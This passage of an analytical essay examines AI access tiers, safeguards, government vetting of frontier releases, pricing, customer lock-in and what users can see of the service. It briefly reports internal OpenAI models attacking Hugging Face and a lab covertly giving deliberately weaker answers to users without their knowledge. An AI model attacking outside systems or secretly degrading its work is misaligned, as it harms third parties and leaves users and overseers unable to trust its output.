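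Anthropic had a similar shortage. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for each use. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* quotes Anthropic's promise to restore the model to subscriptions "when sufficient capacity allows us to do so". Fable 5.2 is now part of the paid plans. Anthropic would have had less reason to lift the limit if it had been only a way to earn more.

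### A public model and its restricted twin

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. The company had a strong reason to be careful, because in testing Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

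When a safeguard flags a cybersecurity question that a user has asked Fable 5.2, most Claude apps pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, rather than refusing it outright. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. If the safeguards interfere with their legitimate work, security teams and life scientists can apply to a verification programme for looser ones, and approved security teams can get access to Mythos 5.2.

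Fable is a damaged good in Deneckere and McAfee's sense, since Anthropic did extra work to make the public version less capable. Their theory predicts that the better version will cost more, but Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* lists the same price for both, $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received. This suggests that the safeguards were not mainly a way to charge professionals more for the model without them.

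OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber models for vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, Axios reports. Its approach to biology is similar. Under a plan announced in October, academic labs at US universities can get up to 30 ChatGPT seats free for up to a year but need separate approval to use GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model.

### Would the tier remain if it earned nothing?

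A lab can have both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the same restriction. One way to separate them is to ask whether the lab would keep a tier if it had to give away everything it earned from that tier.

A lab that sells a cyber model only to vetted firms would have reason to keep out unvetted customers even if it earned nothing from the model, because an attacker could do great harm with it and the lab might face lawsuits or new laws. Mythos 5 fits this reasoning, since vetting seems to have reduced Anthropic's sales. Anthropic could have sold it to everyone at the price it was already charging for Fable, and the people whose work the safeguards disrupted would probably have bought more. OpenAI's biology plan is an even clearer example, because OpenAI requires approval even when the seats are free. At the Business plan's annual rate of $20 per seat a month, 30 seats for a year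 would otherwise cost the customer $7,200.

Safety may not fully explain which firms get early access. Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes have often included major enterprise customers, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Starting with these companies has a decent safety rationale, because a flaw in their software can expose millions of people. But they are also the customers a lab most wants to please. Approval rates for applicants who can't spend much, such as small hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used free software, would better show whether labs choose on safety grounds.

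A tier can also earn money indirectly. Limiting early access to a few prestigious partners is good publicity and reduces the load on scarce chips. Free access for academics may win future customers. The test therefore works best for ruling out the crude explanation that a lab restricts a model to charge more for it.

Commercial pressure has made one trust tier less strict. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that directs requests to different models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them. In September Anthropic changed the safeguards to interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity sessions about 60% less often, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Everyone gained if the changes removed only false alarms, but if they also let through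 some dangerous requests, the pursuit of customers widened access too far.

### When the government decides

In June 2026 the US government began to influence access decisions that labs had previously made themselves. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. By its own terms, the order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

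Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to them, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). That would have been a tier based on citizenship, but in practice the whole public lost access. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner called the order the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. The department removed the restrictions on 30 June, after what Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described as repeated changes of mind.

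OpenAI released GPT-5.6 while those controls were in force. On 26 June it gave the strongest version to about 20 partners that Washington had approved, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI publicly objected to making this a long-term practice, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and people who defend computer systems. The public got the model on 9 July, thirteen days after the partners did.

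CNBC reported later that month that the administration had taken over choosing the companies for both labs' early-access programmes. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, and the White House calls participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. It says no single step amounts to licensing, but notes that OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. It also warns that secret rules could allow favouritism. A president could give one party's campaign committee early access and refuse the other's, or delay a company to benefit a rival in which his family had invested. The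 think tank is a political opponent of the administration and presents these as possibilities, not as things that have happened. But it also accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and its point about pressure is hard to dismiss, because a company that has just watched a rival lose its best product is not in a good position to refuse a request.

Some of Trump's allies objected for different reasons. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that restricting the most advanced models would undercut the policy of winning a global race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

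Revenue does not explain why OpenAI accepted a tier that delayed its sales and that it openly disliked. Large companies could still benefit from the tier. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a commentary on the White House's unpublished review framework, argues that the big companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. Big customers may have an advantage too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the "trusted partner" programme as highly sought after in corporate America. A company with lobbyists in Washington is more likely to be admitted than a small firm with equally good reasons to want early access.

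### Models that stay inside the lab

The narrowest tier has no outside customers. It included the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's new frontier models are also in this tier because of its November pause on releases, which is meant to last until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic also restricted its own staff's use of one model, so access can be tiered even within a lab.

A lab can profit from an internal model without selling it, so the lack of sales doesn't rule out a commercial motive for withholding it. If unreleased models contribute to the speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's research, they give the company an advantage that its competitors cannot buy. A lab would have a purely commercial reason to keep a model that was worth more in its own research than on the market, even if the model were perfectly safe.

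Keeping a model inside the lab doesn't make it harmless, as Hugging Face discovered, but it does keep the model away from malicious customers, the danger that Anthropic's filters address. An outsider can't judge a lab's motive without knowing what its staff do with the model while the public waits. A delay for safety testing would look like caution, but competition would be a better explanation if the lab were running the model on thousands of chips to design the next one.

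### Who gets what

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, fears that unequal access will produce a society in which justice and opportunity go to those with the largest AI budgets. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026), he cites a Washington Post report that rich people in affluent areas use AI more, while disadvantaged regions have lagged behind. He also cites a Microsoft estimate that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents, which need a lot of tokens.

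His best example is the law. Landlords usually have lawyers in eviction cases and tenants usually don't. In a Stanford study he cites, law professors preferred an AI's answers to hard legal questions over other law professors' answers 75% of the time. A tenant without a lawyer could gain more from such a model than a landlord who has one, but only if the tenant has access to it.

Unequal use of AI doesn't by itself show unequal access. People in affluent areas are more likely to have office jobs in which a chatbot is useful, and might use AI more even if every plan were free. Frazier also illustrates unequal access with an imaginary restaurant owner whose free chatbot stops after five exchanges. By September, ChatGPT's free plan no longer limited text chat. The owner would still get the weakest current model, though, and upload limits might stop her from having it check a whole folder of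 leases and insurance letters.

How much she loses depends on the task. Anthropic compares Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for most everyday work. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable scored 49.1% and Opus 45.5%. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, Fable scored 41.3% and Opus 21.3%. If OpenAI's own ranking of its models is a guide, both models are well above what free ChatGPT users get. Neither comparison measures how well Luna reads a tenant's lease.

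Prices for strong models are falling quickly. In June, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for Sol. In November, it charged $2 and $10 for Sol's successor. Fable 5.2 costs less than half of what Anthropic charged its partners for Mythos Preview, the first model of that class, announced in April. Mid-tier models offer 90% of flagship capability for one-sixth of the cost, according to Martindale (2026) in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*.

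Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close the gap. One reason to agree is that people use more tokens as prices fall, especially once agents work for hours on a single task. A company that used 25 times as many tokens at a sixth of the price per token would spend about four times as much as before. A small firm that couldn't afford the increase would fall behind even though each token had become cheaper.

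Open-weights models narrow the gap between tiers by improving what people with the least access can use. In January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated that China's best models were about six months behind those of the United States, and many Chinese models have open weights. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that they would be an attractive back-up for some applications. But the largest ones need expensive chips, so most people would still pay a company to run them.

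A six-month lag hardly matters to a student who wants help with algebra, but a small business competing with a larger one may lose a contract in that time. The lag also limits what vetting can achieve, because people whom Anthropic turns away may later find similar abilities in an open model. Vetted defenders still get a valuable head start of some months to repair their systems.

Advertising pays for some of the free access. US users on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans have seen adverts below their answers since 9 February 2026, according to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026). This lets OpenAI serve people who would never subscribe, as long as the adverts bring in more than the answers cost. Adverts also make the cheaper plans slightly more annoying, and annoyance is one of the differences Shapiro and Varian recommended for separating customers. Advertisers usually pay less to reach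 poor people, so adverts fund free access least well where people need it most. Price discrimination can help poorer users, as when OpenAI adjusts the price of Go to local conditions in some countries.

Frazier proposes that Congress fund a monthly allowance of tokens that every American could spend with any certified provider. The money could come from a levy on large AI companies or from funds that now support broadband access. If, for example, 260 million adults each received a million output tokens a month from GPT-6.2 Sol at the November list price of $10, the programme would cost about $31 billion a year. Bulk discounts and unused allowances would reduce that. The allowance would help the restaurant owner more than a cheaper flagship would, but it wouldn't give her access to a model that a lab sells only to vetted firms.

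### Would a nonprofit have fewer tiers?

A nonprofit would still have to pay for chips. In the example with 10 professionals, if it costs 15 to serve a customer with the full model and 3 with the limited one, upgrading a casual user to the full model adds 10 in value but 12 in cost. The nonprofit would do more good by offering that user the limited model and spending the difference elsewhere. If it charged only what each model cost to serve, casual users would choose the limited one. They would pay 3 for something worth 20 to them and be 17 better off, compared with 15 if they bought the full model.

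Now suppose the full model costs only 9 to serve. The extra 6 is less than the 10 that casual users gain, so the charity would give everyone the full model. A company would still offer both versions, because it would make 3,240 after costs from two and at most 2,100 from one. Commercial motives therefore add tiers when the better model costs only a little more to run. When it costs a lot more, a company and a charity would offer the same versions at different prices. The company would charge 20 and 180, and the charity 3 and 15.

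A real charity would probably charge professionals more than 15, since it also has to pay for training. Private nonprofit universities charge wealthy families full fees and use part of the money for scholarships. A nonprofit lab might likewise keep an expensive plan for companies and use the surplus to give schools or legal aid offices a better model than they could otherwise afford.

A lab without commercial incentives would have the same reasons as a commercial lab to vet the users of a dangerous model, and perhaps fewer reasons to relax the vetting when customers complained. Ai2 has no access tiers because it publishes its weights, but its models are too far behind the frontier for this to be very risky. If it built a model like Mythos, it would have to either break its commitment to openness or accept the danger of letting anyone download the model.

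Nobody has yet run a frontier lab as a pure charity, and OpenAI provides only limited evidence about what a nonprofit would do. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, which has more price tiers now than in January, when it listed three paid plans for individuals. But its rule that safety decisions consider only the mission does not apply to prices.

The example also exaggerates the difference between a company and a charity, because it assumes the company has no competitors. A rival could offer casual users the full model for 15 and win all of them. The fall in Sol's price suggests that this kind of pressure is real, but competition protects users only as long as they can take their work to the rival.

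## How users become tied to one provider

Although cancelling ChatGPT or Claude takes only a few clicks, moving the work that has built up around it to another provider can take weeks. A lab that knows this can charge more than it could if customers could leave easily.

Preference, habit and lock-in can all keep a customer with one lab, and a large market share does not show which of them is the reason. The three can be told apart by how customers would respond to an offer to move them to a rival for free, with every file, setting and connection in working order. Customers who prefer their provider would decline. Customers who stay out of habit might accept, but they could have left without the help, since a habit takes almost no effort to break. Locked-in customers would accept because only the expense and effort of moving had kept them.

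### What a provider can charge a customer who would rather not move

The economist Paul Klemperer, whose 1987 papers shaped much of the theory, divided switching costs into three kinds. Transaction costs come from closing one account and opening another. Learning costs arise when a customer's skills work with only one brand. Sellers create artificial costs on purpose, as airlines do with loyalty points. The claim about commercial incentives mainly concerns artificial costs, since the other two kinds would exist even if no lab wanted to keep its users.

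Suppose it costs a company $1,200 per employee to move to another AI provider, mostly in lost working time. The two products are equally good, and the company looks a year ahead. If its provider charges p a month per employee and the rival charges r, the company stays as long as

12p ≤ 12r + 1,200, which means p − r ≤ 100.

The provider can therefore charge up to $100 a month more than an equally good rival. This limit depends on how far ahead the company plans and how good the rival is.

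| How far ahead the company looks | Highest extra charge, equal rival | Highest extra charge, rival worth $50 a month more |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $200 | $150 |
| 12 months | $100 | $50 |
| 24 months | $50 | $0 |

Rapid progress in AI can both strengthen and weaken a provider's hold on its customers. A company that expects to switch again in six months has little time to recover the cost of moving, so its current provider can charge it more. But if a rival releases a much better model, that extra charge shrinks or disappears.

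Providers that expect to profit from customers later will compete to sign them up now. Suppose a lab spends $120 a month to serve each employee, and customers buy for two years. In the second year the lab can charge $220 a month, even though a rival would offer $120, because its customers are by then tied to it. Since the lab will earn $1,200 per employee above cost that year, competition could push its first-year price down to $20 a month. The customer would then pay $240 per employee in the first year and $2,640 in the second, for a total of $2,880, the same as two years at $120 a month.

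In this example, lock-in changes when customers pay, but not how much they pay overall. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe the same pattern, in which firms win customers through introductory offers and price wars, then profit from their power over them. They accept that fierce early competition can sometimes make up for the later prices, but think that incompatible products more often weaken competition and that firms probably make their products incompatible too often.

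The losses are clearer when a provider has created part of the switching cost itself. Suppose a rival charges the same price but is worth $60 a month more to the company, or $720 over the year. If moving costs $300, the company gains $420 by switching. But if its current provider adds $900 to that cost by making data hard to export, moving costs $1,200 and the company stays.

Falling prices don't show whether AI labs are following this pattern. A lab with one public price list can't easily overcharge old customers without also putting off new ones, who matter more while the market is growing quickly. The theory would therefore predict low prices now and higher ones when growth slows. Ordinary competition and cheaper computing could also explain low prices now, so the theory can't be tested well until growth slows.

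### What users would have to leave behind

| Source of the tie | Why moving is costly | What a user can take along |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and chat history | The new assistant lacks the user's background and past work | Chats as a file, and memories as text |
| Prompts and agents tuned to one model | Staff must adapt and test them again | The prompts and code, but not the weights of a customised closed model |
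| Connected tools | Someone must reconnect them and grant permission again | Connectors that follow a shared standard |
| Staff training | People work more slowly at first | Most general skills |
| Credits and spending commitments | The customer loses unused credit, or still owes money | Usually nothing |
| Exclusive distribution | The rival is missing from the app or cloud the customer uses | Nothing, since the obstacle is not data |

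Memory is probably the first thing individual users notice tying them to a provider. ChatGPT and Claude both let people download their conversations, but a rival's app may not be able to display the file as a usable chat history. Memories are easier to move, because a user can ask the old assistant to write out what it has stored and paste the answer into the new one. Anthropic has built an import feature based on this method. It takes minutes, but the summary can leave out details that the user won't notice are missing until later.

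For companies, agents are usually the bigger obstacle to switching providers. Anyone can copy the text of a prompt, but instructions that work well with one model may produce errors with another. If a firm of 20 people runs 40 agents, and a programmer who costs $100 an hour needs six hours to adapt and test each one, the move costs $24,000, which is the $1,200 per employee in the example.

Firms would incur part of that cost even if they stayed with the same lab, because they also have to test their agents again when they upgrade to a newer model or when the lab retires the old one. Trying a competitor at that point adds fairly little to the cost, so a lab that often retires models gives its customers regular opportunities to leave.

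Shared standards have reduced the work of reconnecting tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives models a common way to connect to outside software such as a calendar or a database. Connecting five AI apps to 20 tools could take up to 100 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but only 25 implementations with one, because each app and each tool needs to support it only once. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also adopted MCP, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A company that changes models can keep its connectors, but it still has to set up logins and decide again what the new agent may access.

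Many API providers, including Google and Anthropic, accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer may be able to switch a basic application between them by changing only the address, key and model name. Code that relies on features only one lab offers is harder to move.

Prepaid money is harder to move between providers than data. Since October, Anthropic's Max, Ultra and Team plans have included monthly credits for its API, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. Subscribers who build with these credits get a discount and a small reason to stay. Large companies often commit to spending a certain amount with a cloud provider over several years. This ties them more to the cloud provider than to a model, because the big cloud providers sell models from several labs. Claude, for example, is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

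### When Anthropic restricted outside tools

Many programmers use a model through software that another company makes. This software, often called a harness, sends instructions to the model, runs the code the model writes and returns the results. Harnesses that work with several models make it easy to change labs, so a lab that blocks them removes one of the ways its customers can switch to a competitor.

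In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice. Reports had just appeared that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, a coding tool, for $3 billion. *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed the reported deal was the main reason. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity.

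The later disputes were about subscriptions. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked third-party programs that had been posing as its coding tool, Claude Code, to use customers' flat-rate plans. One of them was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, said that these programs caused bugs that the company could not diagnose and that users blamed on Claude. Developers suspected that money was the bigger reason. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports one developer's estimate that a month of heavy use could cost over $1,000 at API prices, while the top subscription cost $200.

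In April Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering outside tools altogether. Customers could still use the popular agent program OpenClaw with Claude, but had to pay by use. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that demand was outrunning capacity and that the plans "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). Anthropic offered refunds and a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports that the same work now cost its writer, a self-described demanding user, $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days.

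OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of copying his software's popular features and then shutting out open-source competitors. He had joined OpenAI by then, so he was not a neutral observer. He also credited Cherny with softening the change. Cherny had contributed improvements that let OpenClaw reuse text the model had already processed, which made it cheaper to run.

Anthropic soon changed course. In May it announced that outside tools would return to paid plans with a separate monthly credit, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) puts at $20 to $200 depending on the plan. Unused credit would have expired each month. On 15 June Anthropic paused the credit scheme, and it says that outside apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits. Yet its *Legal and compliance* page bars outside developers from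 building a Claude login into their products or routing requests through their users' plans. These two rules are hard to reconcile, and a small developer might reasonably hesitate to build a business on them.

The cost explanation for the April change is credible, because agents can run all night, unlike people, and Anthropic was short of chips. Anthropic also kept the API open to the same tools, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to destroy them. But whatever the motive, charging full price for outside tools while discounting Claude Code steers people towards Anthropic's own software. The discount looks a lot like the low first-year price in the theory, because it lasts only while customers get used to working with the seller's product.

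The Windsurf case is stronger evidence of a competitive motive, since Windsurf offered to pay and Anthropic refused. But Anthropic seems to have wanted to keep Claude away from a rival more than to trap users. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude with their own API key, and Windsurf quickly offered them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a quarter off the usual rate.

Other labs have acted according to their position in the market. Paying users of Google's coding product complained on the company's developer forum that it had banned them for using outside tools. *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)* asked for temporary limits instead of permanent bans. OpenAI, which was trying to win programmers from Anthropic, welcomed outside tools and gave new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens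 Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). In the earlier example, two free months would cover a third of the cost of moving for a $200 plan and one-thirtieth for a $20 plan.

### The clouds behind the labs

Labs, too, can become locked in to the cloud companies that rent them chips and invest in them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about three such partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) explains that the contracts required the labs to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. Anthropic, for example, reportedly promised in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years.

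The staff also found technical obstacles. Amazon and Google design AI chips that customers can use only in their own clouds, and software written for one kind of chip may need rewriting for another. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in July 2019. A change to OpenAI's public code suggests the company was still moving 17 months later.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. The FTC's staff were more cautious, writing that switching costs *could* rise. They relied on company information from no later than September 2024 and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners partly dissented. One of them, Ferguson (2025), stressed what AI could do for innovation and growth in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N.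 Ferguson*. He became chair three days later.

The best-known exclusive arrangement has since loosened. OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft on 27 April:

- OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud. They still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.
- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
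- OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI.

Customers of other clouds gain from this, because they can buy OpenAI's models without also becoming Azure customers. But OpenAI itself remains heavily committed to Azure. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and that its agreements brought Microsoft $10 billion in one quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Even if all of that had been cloud spending, OpenAI would need more than six years at that pace to spend $250 billion.

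In February, OpenAI also made Amazon's cloud the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of agents, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). At the same time, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. A company that wants Frontier but has committed its budget to Google's cloud would gain little from the new freedom in the Microsoft contract.

Competition authorities have been slow to find fault with the partnerships themselves. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). Joel Bamford of the CMA said that Microsoft had not gained control over OpenAI. He warned that the decision was about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition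 concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

European regulators went further in a case about distribution. Meta had barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, leaving only its own, and later offered to let them back for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access for up to three years while it investigates. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of competition policy, said the fee was too high for competitors to survive (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal and complained that some of the world's largest companies would now get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for.

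The Commission's full decision rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified banning them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order is provisional, and WhatsApp users could always open ChatGPT in another app. But people who spend their day in one messaging service are likely to use whatever assistant they find there, so excluding rivals could give Meta a lasting advantage.

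### How readily customers move

Businesses have changed their spending quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards, bases its figures on spending by its own customers, roughly 50,000 American businesses. Payment records are better evidence than surveys of what firms buy, but Ramp's customers tend to be younger and more technical than the average business. Firms can also pay both labs, so Anthropic could have overtaken OpenAI without OpenAI losing any customers.

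Two surveys by venture capital firms give a more mixed picture, though both are from 2025. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders at companies. Only 11% had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing. With a sample this small, the 11% could easily be off by five points in either direction. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier.

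These results are compatible. A firm that already uses five models can shift work between them without dropping a provider, so it would not count as having switched. The 66% figure is also not proof of lock-in, because a customer has no reason to leave a lab that keeps pace with its rivals. Asking firms whether they had turned down a better offer because of the cost of moving would test for lock-in more directly.

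People who advise investors expect switching costs to grow, and they consider this a good thing. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within about six to 12 months, but switching costs don't, because companies have built Claude Code deep into the systems that test and release their software. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes describes the commercial incentive frankly. He says one hurdle Anthropic still faces is becoming so integrated into clients' work that it would be "almost impossible to switch".

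Some customers are already finding ways to avoid being tied to one provider. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that developers have run Anthropic's coding tool with cheaper models, including OpenAI's. They kept the software they had learned and replaced only the model, which they found expensive. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that some open-source models were as good "without the price tag", and called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models existential.

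Open weights probably weaken lock-in more than any data-export feature. Several companies can host the same downloadable model, so a customer can switch hosts, or run the model on its own machines, and keep the model its agents were tuned for. For work that needs the best closed model, though, an open model is only a fallback.

The evidence suggests that lock-in to any one model is still weak for businesses that planned from the start to use several. It is stronger for firms that have built many agents around one lab's special features. There is little direct evidence about ordinary people with years of chats in one app.

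### What the EU Data Act requires

The European Union's Data Act has set rules for changing cloud providers since 12 September 2025. A provider may require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. It must let the customer take data in a common format that software can read. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for the switch, including the transfer of data out of its systems. FTC staff had also named fees for such transfers as a possible obstacle to switching.

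The act covers "data processing services", meaning computing that customers rent on demand over a network, including online software as well as raw computing power. A model API or a business chatbot plan probably fits this definition, but lawmakers did not write it with chatbots in mind, and its exact scope is unsettled.

If the act applies, customers should be able to take their uploaded files, saved prompts and past answers with them. They could not demand a lab's model, because the act excludes providers' trade secrets and intellectual property. A model customised with a client's data is a harder case, since the client supplied the data and the lab owns nearly everything else. Individuals have a separate right under EU privacy law to a copy of the personal data they provided.

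The act would do little about the largest cost in the earlier example, the $24,000 for adapting and testing agents. Only providers of basic infrastructure must help a customer get comparable results from the new service. Software providers must offer open interfaces and export data, but the customer is responsible for making prompts work elsewhere. The act also allows fixed-term contracts with proportionate penalties for leaving early, so a company that has committed to three years of spending may still have to pay part of it.

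### Does a mission make it easier to leave?

OpenAI's Charter, which the company must treat as its principles for pursuing the mission, commits it to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The clause was probably written to stop a small group from using AGI to dominate everyone else, which is far more serious than a firm finding it tedious to replace its coding assistant. But if most companies and governments came to depend on one lab and could not leave, the lab would have a good deal of power over them. Directors could reasonably decide, well before then, that the mission requires them to make sure customers can switch providers.

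Nothing clearly obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to make it easy for customers to leave. OpenAI's mission-only rule would not normally cover contracts or export features, and Anthropic's stated public benefit does not mention concentrated power. Anthropic does address it in Claude's constitution, which tells the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But that document governs Claude's behavior and gives customers no right to leave on easy terms.

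A public benefit corporation's directors may give up revenue to make it easier for users to leave, and some of Anthropic's actions look like examples of this. It created MCP and gave it away, and it built a tool for importing memories. But both also served its interests. When Anthropic introduced MCP, far more people used ChatGPT than Claude, and a challenger gains from anything that makes products interchangeable. The import tool brings in customers. By the time Anthropic had the most popular coding tool and too few chips, it was restricting outside software, while OpenAI, now the challenger in that market, was welcoming it.

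Google, which has no mission duty, restricted outside tools much as Anthropic did. Market position is therefore a better predictor than legal form of how these three companies treated outside tools. A harder test of a mission would be whether a market leader makes it easier for customers to leave while it is losing them.

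## What users can see of the service they use

Customers can take their work elsewhere when a service gets worse, but only if they notice. That depends on visibility, meaning what users can learn about the service they use: which model answered, how it reasoned, what limits apply, what happens to their data, who paid for a suggestion, and when the model will change or disappear. A lab can be open with the public about a model and still leave users unsure about the service they are getting, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

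Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph of its 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Fable would give deliberately weaker answers to requests about building frontier language models. The company wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). The methods included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anyone who read the card knew that the limit existed, but could not tell whether it had weakened a particular answer.

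Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. They probably send more than average, which would lower the share, but an AI research group could still have received many poor answers that it couldn't explain.

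Anthropic justified the limit on safety grounds, saying that recent models can speed up their own development. It also said the limit would help enforce its terms of service, which ban using Claude to develop competing models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports an objection from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, that Anthropic would keep using its best model for research on AI development while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. His objection is strong if Anthropic aimed to slow the frontier, but weaker if it aimed to hold back the least careful developers.

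The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limit visible. Fortune (2026) reports that flagged requests would openly go to a weaker model, and programmers using the API would get a reason. On 11 June, Anthropic noted the earlier version of the safeguards in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026).

### Which model answered

ChatGPT can also answer with a different model from the one a user expects. OpenAI made this routine with GPT-5 in August 2025. A router picked a model for each message, sending simple questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons first. OpenAI listed these models in its system card (Fortune, 2025), but a user who got a bad answer could not easily see which one had written it. *ChatGPT's model picker is back, and it's complicated* reports that the router seemed largely broken on launch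 day, so some users thought GPT-5 was worse than the models it replaced.

Within days OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. The Decoder reports that users could also hover over a button to see which model had produced an answer. In December OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to the cheapest plan, and gave them the fastest and cheapest model of the series by default (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*). Those users could be more certain which model they were using, but its answers to hard questions were probably worse.

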